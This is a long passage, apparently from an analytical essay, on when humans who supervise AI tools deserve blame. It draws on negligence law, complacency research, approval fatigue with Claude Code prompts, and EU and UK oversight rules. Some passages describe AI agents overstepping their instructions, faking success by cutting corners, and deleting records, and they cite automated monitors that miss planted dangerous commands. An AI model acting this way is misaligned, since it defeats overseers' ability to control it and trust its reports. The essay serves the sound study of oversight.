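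More warnings do not always make a supervisor better informed. Selbst describes software that warns doctors about drug interactions so often that they start ignoring it or switch it off. The software also records that they did so, which gives a lawyer or manager evidence that the doctor disregarded a warning. If the system showed the doctor 80 irrelevant alerts that day, that record is much weaker evidence than it seems. An assessor should count how many warnings the doctor received and how many were useful before treating the relevant one as notice of the danger.

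Useful warnings may never appear. Selbst argues that companies' secrecy hides how their systems fail, that local differences may prevent clear patterns from forming, and that the technology may change before people agree on what counts as reasonable use. Htin adds that non-disclosure agreements and internal logs can conceal failures. If a developer or hospital kept earlier incidents from supervisors, it should not be able to use its records of those incidents as proof that a supervisor should have foreseen the failure.

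## When relying on the AI without checking is reasonable

A supervisor can be right not to check for a failure even if they could have foreseen it. Checks take time, and a supervisor who verified everything would be redoing the AI's work. Reasonable reliance means acting on a system's output without checking it further when the known risk does not justify a check. In a log, this looks the same as at-risk behaviour, because in both cases the supervisor approved the output without further checks.

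### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

Accident reports often call a supervisor who missed a failure complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even a supervisor who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. Suppose a supervisor glances at each of ten screens once every ten minutes, and no other schedule would work better. This supervisor will miss a fault that shows for only four minutes 60% of the time.

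To call the supervisor complacent, an investigator would have to show that the supervisor checked less often than the best schedule required. A missed fault alone does not show this. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Later researchers put the comparison into their definitions. According to Innes-Jones's *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, Parasuraman and Manzey count monitoring as complacent if it is less frequent than some optimum and observably affects performance. The second condition makes the judgment depend on luck again, since someone who hardly ever checks is not complacent until a failure happens to get past them. An assessor judging conduct should leave that condition out, though it may suit laboratory research.

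The optimal level of monitoring is also hard to determine. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a model to measure how efficiently people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the others. Complacency doesn't seem to explain this, because they became more efficient over time and complacency should have made them less efficient. Few workplaces have such a model, so an assessor usually needs a rougher standard.

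### The Learned Hand rule

Negligence law has such a standard, and it comes from a case about a missing supervisor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was at fault because nobody was aboard its barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the lines gave way, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

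Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B < PL. The danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, so the duty varies with time and place. But "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse.

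The court also reasoned that the tug's crew would have ignored any protest from the attendant about the lines, so his presence would not have kept the barge at the pier. But he would have found the damage and called for help, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damages from the sinking.

An AI supervisor's check may also fail to prevent the harm, so it helps to give this possibility its own place in the formula. A check is worth making when

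cost of the check < failure rate × chance that the check catches the failure × loss

Suppose a clerk approves supplier payments that an AI tool has matched to invoices. A bad match sends £50,000 to a fraudster. Looking up the supplier's bank details takes the clerk two minutes, costs the employer £2 in wages, and catches 60% of bad matches.

| Failure rate | What a check is worth | At a cost of £2 |
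|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £30 | Check |
| 1 in 10,000 | £3 | Check |
| 1 in 15,000 | £2 | Break even |
| 1 in 100,000 | £0.30 | Rely on the tool |

If the tool fails once in 100,000 payments, checking every payment costs £2 per payment and saves an average of 30p. When an unchecked payment goes wrong, the employer loses £50,000. A two-minute check could have prevented that loss, but nobody could have known which of the 100,000 payments to check.

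Warning signs make a check more valuable. If the supplier's bank details changed the day before and the chance of fraud for such payments is 1 in 20, a check is worth £1,500, and the clerk should do it however reliable the tool is on average.

Checking can also do damage. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. If the clerk wrongly holds up 1% of good payments and each delay costs £100, this adds £1 to the expected cost of every check. The break-even failure rate then rises from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10,000.

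The rule has weaknesses. It treats a pound the employer saves on wages as equal to a pound the customer loses, although the customer never agreed to the saving. It is also awkward to apply when the harm is a death. Htin, who applies the Hand formula to AI oversight, acknowledges that scholars have proposed non-economic tests of negligence. Still, a hospital that decides how many staff will check the AI's output has already traded cost against harm, even if it never wrote the numbers down.

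### What the supervisor knew

An assessor should use the failure rate that the supervisor had good reason to believe at the time. Suppose the payment tool actually fails once in 1,000 payments, so a check is worth £30. The clerk does not check, and £50,000 goes to a fraudster.

| Why the clerk did not check | Category |
|---|---|
| A phone call interrupted the clerk, who then thought the check was done | Human error |
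| The employer had said that the tool failed once in 100,000 payments and that the clerk need not check routine ones | Reasonable reliance |
| The clerk knew the true rate and the instruction to check, but after a year without trouble believed the tool no longer failed | At-risk behaviour |
| The clerk knew that fraudsters were exploiting changed bank details, saw changed details on this invoice, and skipped the check to leave early | Reckless conduct |

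The clerk acted on false information from the employer and had no reason to doubt it. Whoever supplied the figure should be held responsible for the error.

The clerk who had a year without trouble also acted on a false belief, despite having been given better information. If that clerk approved 500 payments in the year, a tool that fails once in 1,000 payments would still have a 61% chance of making no errors, so the quiet year was weak evidence that the tool was reliable. Most people would not work this out, so the manager has reason to coach the clerk and show them the figure.

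The last clerk was reckless because they saw the particular danger, understood how large the loss could be, and had no reason for skipping the check that was good enough to justify the risk. If the clerk had skipped the check to leave early but had not noticed the changed details, the conduct would probably be at-risk behaviour.

Sometimes the employer requires a check that the rule does not support. If the failure rate really is 1 in 100,000, a clerk who skips a mandatory £2 check breaks a procedure but adds very little risk. Under Reason's tree, the assessor would ask whether the procedure was workable, and Marx would not infer recklessness from breaking it. But the employer may know something the clerk does not, such as a recent warning from its bank, so the clerk should tell the employer that the check seems wasteful and keep making it until the employer answers.

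### Drifting into fewer checks

Few supervisors decide on a particular day to stop checking. In UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a practitioner describes watching people use AI for legal review and fraud detection. By the third month, most of them accepted the AI's recommendation by default and used their own judgment only when something felt wrong. When the practitioner asked what would cause that feeling, the users struggled to answer.

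This is one person's observation, not a measured result, but it suggests asking the clerk what would prompt a closer check of a payment. A clerk who answers "changed bank details, or any new supplier" has been relying on the tool selectively, while one who cannot name anything has probably drifted into relying on it without deciding when to check. People can invent such answers after an accident, so the assessor should look in the log for earlier payments with changed details and see whether the clerk spent longer on them.

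Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a decision in which people weigh a lighter workload against the risk of a failure. They act on the risk they perceive, which falls as they gain experience without incident. Innes-Jones also cites research by Dillon and Tinsley, who found that managers who had experienced a near miss perceived less risk and made riskier decisions than managers who had not. A clerk who stops a fraudulent payment at the last moment might similarly conclude that the safeguards work.

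Very little experience may be enough to make people complacent. In 2015, a group of British track workers near Doncaster walked back along a railway line without having the trains stopped, and nothing happened. According to Aerossurance's account of the official investigation, they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and then had a near miss. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. Investigators also applied the label "complacency and over familiarity" to 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents they examined from 2005 onwards, so the label does not help much in deciding which workers deserve blame.

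Innes-Jones would instead distinguish people who do not perceive a risk from people who perceive it but tolerate it. This resembles Marx's line between at-risk and reckless behaviour. Innes-Jones also cites studies in which risky behaviour was associated mainly with misperceiving risk, not with a high tolerance for it. If the same holds for people who supervise AI, most of those who drift need better information about how often the system fails.

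### Unknown and changing failure rates

Usually nobody has told the supervisor the failure rate, and experience is a poor substitute when the possible loss is large. Even after 500 payments without an error, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, at which a check would be worth £180. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 15,000, somebody would have to check about 45,000 payments and find no failures, which would cost £90,000 at £2 each.

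No clerk alone can determine how often the system misses cases it should flag, but an employer with many clerks can pool their results. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* recommends regularly sampling cases that the system cleared and having a person review them as though the system had given no answer. Most quality checks cover only the alerts, so they cannot reveal what the system failed to flag.

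Even then, some failures are hard to count. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists ways AI agents can seem to succeed when they haven't, such as losing track of earlier decisions or cutting corners to finish a task. A reviewer who checks only that the agent finished will undercount its failures.

Failure rates also change. Gaube and colleagues warn of model drift, where an AI system's performance degrades over time. Suppose the payment tool's failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A clerk who still spot-checks one payment in 50 would, on average, approve about 83,000 payments, about 83 of them bad, before catching a failure. The fraud would surely come to light some other way first.

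Each check also gives a little information about the failure rate, a benefit the rule leaves out. Employers therefore have good reason to keep sampling even when the errors a check is likely to catch no longer justify the time it takes. But a single clerk's spot checks reveal so little that this is a weak reason to blame one clerk for stopping. A clerk is at fault if they learned of a change, such as an update or a run of complaints from suppliers, and carried on as before.

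### When failures go together

The examples so far treat each failure as separate, but one fault in an AI system can affect many outputs at once. Suppose the payment tool handles invoices in batches of 40, and any failure affects the whole batch. The failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, but one check can prevent 40 losses, totalling £2 million. Checking one payment in each batch is worth £12, although checking every payment separately is not worth the cost. A clerk who knows that errors come in batches and checks no payments has less of an excuse than if errors occurred one at a time at the same overall rate.

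The supervisor and the machine may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that can measure this overlap. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones they were asked to approve, and Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
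|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall. Of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, they caught six, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding these testers after the automated check would raise a company's catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

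Six is a small number, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But when another safeguard comes first, the formula must use the supervisor's chance of catching what that safeguard let through. An employer that uses the supervisor's overall catch rate instead will overestimate the value of the human check and be too quick to blame the supervisor.

### Checks beyond the supervisor's ability

For the tools Selbst had in mind, which find patterns no person can see, Htin argues that the burden of verification "effectively approaches infinity", so the Hand formula offers no useful comparison. It seems simpler to say that checking has almost no chance of catching an error, because a doctor can look at a scan for two minutes with no more effort than usual but can't see the pattern the tool found.

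Describing the problem as a low catch rate usefully directs attention to other checks. The doctor might not see the pattern but could order another scan. If the scan cost £800 and caught 90% of errors that would otherwise cost £50,000 each, it would be worth ordering when the chance of error was above about 1 in 56. Scanning every patient again would be far too expensive, but a second scan may be right for someone whose symptoms do not fit the AI's result.

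According to Gaube and colleagues, how well error detection works depends on whether people can detect the errors, whether this particular overseer can, and whether the available interventions work. If no affordable check meets these conditions, a hospital should not count its doctors as a safeguard.

### Too little time to check

A supervisor may not have time to check every output. Suppose the clerk receives 300 payments in a shift and has four hours to check them. At two minutes each, the clerk can check 120 but not the other 180. Checking one payment means leaving another unchecked, so the clerk should start with those where a check is most useful, such as large payments and payments to new suppliers.

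If the fraud is in one of the remaining 180 payments, the assessor should ask how the clerk chose which ones to check. A clerk who checked the riskiest payments first has done what the job allowed. A clerk who checked the easiest ones to meet a target is more open to criticism, although the employer should ask why it set a target that rewarded this.

The same arithmetic can show that, under Hand's rule, the negligent act was the employer's understaffing. If a check is worth £30, leaving 180 payments unchecked creates an expected loss of £5,400 a shift, while the extra six hours of wages would cost £360.

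### Approval prompts

Coding agents often ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, and about a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

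A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands are safe, a careful user should approve about 97%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Some may sensibly focus on plans rather than single commands, because a few minutes of reading a plan can prevent hours of wasted work.

The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, because approving those commands was always wrong. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers may do better on their own projects. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which would normally make people more careful.

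A prompt can stop being worth answering as the engineer's attention falls. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 hides a command that would do £10,000 of damage, and that answering a prompt takes five seconds, or about 8p of the engineer's time. If the engineer catches 17% of these commands, each answer prevents an average of 17p of damage. If that rate falls to 5% late in the day, each answer prevents only 5p, which is less than it costs. The later prompts then waste the engineer's time, while still giving the company a record of human approval for everything the agent did.

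An engineer who approves a bad command at the sixtieth prompt of a session has usually made a human error, and the remedy is to send fewer prompts. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had started building a tool to reduce prompts before Anthropic offered one. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the Nuro engineer's tool automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

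Switching off the permission prompts is a choice that an assessor can judge. It may be reasonable in an isolated test environment where the agent can't destroy anything of value, but it is at least at-risk behaviour when the agent has access to a customer database. The setting that disables Claude Code's prompts is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", so an engineer who used it would struggle to claim they didn't know about the danger.

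On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check, rather than user approval, the default for individual and team subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%.

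An engineer who relies on the AI for ordinary coding has a good defence, because it catches far more problems than most people do. The defence is weaker for live systems, where Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer who has read that advice and ignores it knows the type of risk and the check Anthropic recommends.

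### What official guidance expects

Professional and legal bodies rarely say how many outputs a person must check, and more often describe the conditions under which checking could work. UK government guidance makes meaningful oversight depend on reviewers having enough expertise, time and authority, according to GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A reviewer without expertise will catch fewer errors, one without time cannot check properly, and one without authority may find an error but be unable to prevent the resulting loss.

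India's central bank takes a similar approach in draft guidance from 2026. According to the newsletter writer apurvap in *The rules you write for yourself*, the draft requires human oversight to be designed to guard against over-reliance on models and decision fatigue. It also requires kill switches and accountability that nobody can delegate. Under guidance like this, a bank that gives a clerk too many approvals to handle could not treat the clerk's fatigue as a purely personal failing, though someone at the bank would still have to answer for the result.

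In the United States, Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to piece together a standard of care for AI from several sources, because no single federal standard exists. Legislatures can set specific duties, as the legal site Lawfare explains, and some situations call for customary care instead of the usual reasonable care. Custom could help an engineer if the whole profession approves prompts without checking them. Judge Learned Hand also allowed for custom when he left open whether the usual practice in the harbour might excuse a barge attendant who went ashore at night.

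Courts are stricter about invented sources. apurvap quotes a ruling that a decision based on "fake and hallucinated" material is no decision at all and that a court must set it aside. This fits the rule well, because checking that a cited case exists takes a few minutes and catches nearly every invention, while a false citation can undo a whole judgment. A lawyer could rarely show that the check was not worth making. Checking whether the AI has interpreted a real case correctly takes longer, and how much of that checking a lawyer owes should depend more on what is at stake.

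### Blamed for following and blamed for overriding

Franchina's air traffic controller could be at fault for rejecting good advice or for accepting bad advice. Htin finds the same double bind among social workers who use predictive tools. Critics accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, or of enforcing the tool's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

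Even a supervisor who judges carefully faces this problem, because the right decision can often turn out badly. Suppose a tool rates a child as low risk, but a social worker is worried by something they saw on a visit. Suppose also that the tool is right in 70% of such cases, and that leaving a child in danger is ten times as harmful as intervening unnecessarily.

| Decision | Chance of being wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected harm |
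|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Override it | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |

The social worker should override the tool, even though the override will be wrong 70% of the time. A manager who counted only the failed overrides would conclude that the social worker should trust the tool more. Following the tool could improve the social worker's record, but children would be worse off.

Employers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which mistake is worse and telling staff which way to lean when they are unsure. Employers should also review some cases where the supervisor agreed with the AI and nothing went wrong. If they examine only the overrides, staff will learn that agreeing is safer for them.

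After an incident, the assessor should imagine that the supervisor had made the opposite choice on the same information, with an equally bad result. If the assessor would have blamed the supervisor then too, the blame rests mostly on the outcome. The assessor should go back to what the supervisor knew, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether another check was worth making before they decided. For example, a social worker who intervened after seeing and recording something troubling on a visit has a defence even if the intervention proved unnecessary. A social worker who accepted the AI's score without opening the child's file has no such defence, because that was careless whether or not the score was right.

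## Whether the supervisor could intervene, and who designed the job

A social worker who accepts an AI's score without opening the child's file could easily have opened it. Culpability tests mostly presuppose that the person could have acted differently, but a supervisor may have a stop button within reach and still have no real chance of preventing the harm.

### Information, time, skill and authority

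*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that holding a person responsible for an AI-assisted decision may be legitimate if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. This gives four conditions for holding a supervisor responsible.

| Condition | The supervisor had it if | How a supervisor with formal power can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Something they could see or hear showed that there was a problem | A clerk can block payments, but the screen does not show that the bank details changed |
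| Time | They could notice, decide and act before the harm was irreversible | An engineer can stop an agent, but only after it has finished |
| Skill | They could recognise the problem and carry out the right response under pressure | A pilot can take over from the autopilot, but has hardly flown by hand for years |
| Authority | They could act without someone overruling or punishing them | A benefits officer can override the AI, but the manager counts overrides against staff |

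Suppose an AI agent starts deleting 12,000 customer records at 500 a second, which takes 24 seconds. An alert reaches the engineer after 10 seconds. The engineer takes 8 seconds to open and read it, 5 to work out what is happening and 3 to stop the agent. That adds up to 26 seconds, two seconds after the last record is deleted. The engineer had the power to stop the agent throughout and responded promptly. If the company had kept a backup, the same response would have been fast enough, because the records could have been restored.

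A 2017 collision shows that people can lack information about their own controls. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. According to Crootof and colleagues, he did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to another station without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the change. The ship seemed impossible to steer. It hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

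An assessor using Reason's tree would not reliably find such problems, because the tree covers whether procedures were workable only if the person knowingly broke one, and the engineer with the 26-second response broke none. The substitution test would clear the engineer, since a peer would also have run out of time, but the result would not show what was missing. An assessor should therefore go through the four conditions first. If one was missing through no fault of the supervisor, the failure to intervene is not culpable. If the supervisor had muted the alerts, the assessor should judge that decision instead.

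A supervisor's authority to intervene is often a matter of degree. A benefits officer who risks a poor review for each override can still override the AI when a family is about to lose its home. The pressure makes the officer less blameworthy but does not excuse approving a decision the officer knows to be disastrous.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology. Her main examples are a nuclear accident and an air crash.

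In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but chose not to shut down the reactor.

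The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps, but their instruments misled them about whether they should. A presidential commission recognised systemic problems at the plant but still concluded that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. That may be true, but a finding about what caused the accident does not establish that the operators were to blame.

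The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft. The correct response was to lower it. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

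These pilots had full authority. Elish also writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, at least early on. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft, monitoring more than flying, and warnings sounded when they responded correctly. An assessor could fairly find both that they made a serious error and that their skill had faded because of how airlines use automation. Airbus had also recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced this aircraft's.

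Elish's most useful argument about the crash is that certification rules leave only the pilot to blame when a handover from the autopilot goes badly. Under US rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the two work together. An employer can create the same problem by testing an AI tool and the staff separately but never testing whether the staff can catch the tool's errors.

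The manufacturer is sometimes blamed instead of the operator, as happened in the press and in lawsuits over the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, a software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they gave more. The technicians could not have known this unless patients complained of pain. Elish suggests that one reason the manufacturer was blamed was timing, because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. After a sudden, highly publicised accident, people look for someone to blame before anyone has examined the software.

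Elish studies how the public and official reports assign blame, not how employers apply culpability tests. A few famous accidents also cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Elish's idea does not clear every operator whom the public blames. For example, Vasquez took blame that Uber partly deserved, but she could have put her phone away.

### When nobody is to blame

If assessors always look past the individual, everyone may escape responsibility. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible, which Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example. It involved so many programmers and executives that the responsibility of key individuals was obscured.

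*What's my role?* describes a concern that software developers can escape responsibility by pointing out that bugs in machine learning are inevitable. It responds that makers of safety-critical systems already accept that some bugs will remain, but must produce evidence that they reduced them. A developer who cannot prevent every failure can still be at fault for skipping a standard test.

Having more than one supervisor can also weaken responsibility. Gaube and colleagues examined an AI hiring system and found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing it and that each might leave the oversight to the other.

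An investigation should not stop at "the system failed", even though that fairly describes many accidents. Investigators should also find out, for example, who chose the type size on the *McCain*'s screen or who kept the reactor running with a faulty pipe. *What's my role?* proposes writing down in advance which person or organisation is responsible for each decision, action or omission. It builds on earlier methods for finding tasks that have no owner, have two owners, or were never communicated to their owner. After an incident, investigators can use this record to look for the person who made a decision and ask what that person knew. Sometimes several people will have made reasonable decisions that combined badly, and then nobody deserves blame.

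### What the supervisor was there to do

It is unfair to blame supervisors for failing at a job that nobody gave them. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what that person should do. They identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several of them.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and biases, or adapt the output to unusual circumstances | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a transfusion the patient would refuse |
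| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system breaks | A pilot takes control when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | A manager meets an employee before deciding on dismissal |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A physician keeps the final say over treatment |
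| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | An official signs off results because a policy requires a signature |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each automated trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | A profession insists that one of its members stays involved |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | A clerk helps applicants use an automated service |

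Missing an error is a failure in the corrective role and sometimes in the resilience role, but a trader whose purpose is to slow down trading has done that job by taking a minute over each approval, even if a bad trade gets through. An employer often realizes only after an accident that it wanted a corrector. The job title is poor evidence of what it wanted before then, so the assessor should look at what the employer trained the supervisor to do and what it measured. If it recorded how many cases a reviewer closed in an hour but never how many errors the reviewer caught, the role was probably closer to a stand-in.

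A supervisor who can correct a system's errors may still miss many of them. Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated findings were wrong. Human reviewers prevented many false accusations, but 44% of the findings they were involved in were still wrong.

Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just adding a person to it. Their list of roles is better suited to regulating systems than to judging individuals, because it doesn't explain how to decide which role someone had when the employer never specified one.

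### Checking oversight before it fails

The framework by Gaube and colleagues is more useful here because it breaks oversight into parts that an employer can check before an accident. A supervisor must monitor and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. The supervisor can intervene only if they are able to act and the action is feasible in the situation.

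A radiologist who uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans may fail to override it for several reasons. The tool's confidence score may be unavailable, or displayed in a corner where the radiologist does not see it. A radiologist who sees a score of 60% may not know whether that is low for this tool. One who understands that the result is doubtful may lack permission to change the report, or the time to read the scan again. An investigator who finds only that the radiologist "failed to override the AI" has not worked out which of these happened.

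All five parts have to work on the same occasion. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the supervisor succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A hospital could inspect each part separately, rate each as good, and still have a safeguard that fails about two times in five.

The framework also covers slower forms of oversight. A radiologist can correct one report in real time, a clinical safety officer can notice over several weeks that the tool is getting worse, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain it. If the tool has been getting worse for months, the radiologist on duty may be the least suitable person to blame, because only someone who sees the combined results could have noticed the decline.

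Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This showed that people could use it to find gaps in responsibility, but not that using it prevents accidents. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, so developers may need to build in limits beforehand.

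Gaube and colleagues' framework includes willingness to act in a supervisor's ability to intervene. For someone designing a safeguard, an unwilling supervisor is as useless as an untrained one, but someone assessing culpability should not excuse a supervisor merely for being unwilling. A supervisor who kept quiet because the manager had punished the last person who stopped the system lacked authority, while one who could not be bothered may be culpable.

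### Htin's duties for deployers and developers

Htin would use negligence law to move responsibility towards the organisations that create these conditions. An organisation that deploys an AI system would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. For high-stakes decisions, it would have to use systems that show when they are uncertain and which data mattered most. It would also have to build in useful friction, such as requiring a judge to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the AI's risk score.

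A developer would have to show that people can oversee its product. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut that presumption by proving it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Developers and deployers would share a duty to monitor the system and report failures.

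This puts the duties on the parties with the most control over the supervisor's job, but the details are less convincing. Htin writes that if a deployer skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But under the Hand rule, skipping a step counts as a breach only if the step would have made the harm less likely, so an organisation would not be negligent for leaving out a useless display.

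That risk is real, because Gaube and colleagues report that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. Friction can also fail, as approval fatigue among Claude Code's users shows. Making a judge write down reasons is more promising because it requires independent thought, but Htin cites no evidence that it would prevent errors where AI supervisors work.

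The defence for developers is also generous, because a company can follow every step of a risk management standard and still sell a tool that no supervisor can check. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns about symbolic compliance and standards that are easy to game. A better defence would require the developer to show how often typical users caught the tool's known errors in a realistic test.

Htin also assumes that developers can make a system understandable for much less than it would cost all its users to check it. Htin gives no figures for this, and accepts elsewhere that even the developers often don't know what caused a failure. It may be that nobody can make some systems easy to oversee, and that hospitals should not use them for decisions where a missed error could kill.

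Htin's duties also do not determine what should happen to the supervisor. A supervisor might ignore a clear warning even if the company meets all of those duties, or try hard even if it meets none.

### The EU and British rules

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to let the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. In the list reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

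Together these rules cover information, skill and authority, but neither list mentions time. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough staff, but a hospital could give a radiologist training, authority and a stop button and still allow only thirty seconds for each scan.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. They argue that it concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. Making supervisors aware of the bias is also unlikely to prevent it.

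As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
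| High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start | Mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly; those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Applies now, in a weaker form |

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now has a weaker requirement, to take measures to support that literacy. The main change to Article 26 is the delay, since its wording on competence, training and authority is unchanged in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as consolidated in July 2026.

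A supervisor who misses an AI error this month therefore cannot say that the employer broke Article 26. An assessor can still use the article as a description of what a competent employer should provide. It will also help investigators, because deployers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers will also have to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk.

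Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead removes the duty to supervise. The person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is its "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must be fit to take over.

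If the car needs the person to drive, the Act requires it to issue a "transition demand" that gives them enough time to take control, and to keep driving safely in the meantime. The car must also handle the situation safely if the person does not respond. The immunity ends when the transition period ends, so someone who sleeps through the demand can be liable as a driver from then on.

The immunity does not cover people who supervise a car continuously, although humans do that task badly. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A driver supervising a system like Tesla's Autopilot is monitoring in this way, and so was Vasquez. Nobody can yet rely on the scheme for an ordinary private car. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

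The British rule works because a car can pull over if nobody responds. A hospital has no similar fallback when a tool misses a cancer without indicating any uncertainty. Lawmakers could still adopt the principle that people are answerable for the AI's work only after it has handed them the task with enough time to do it.
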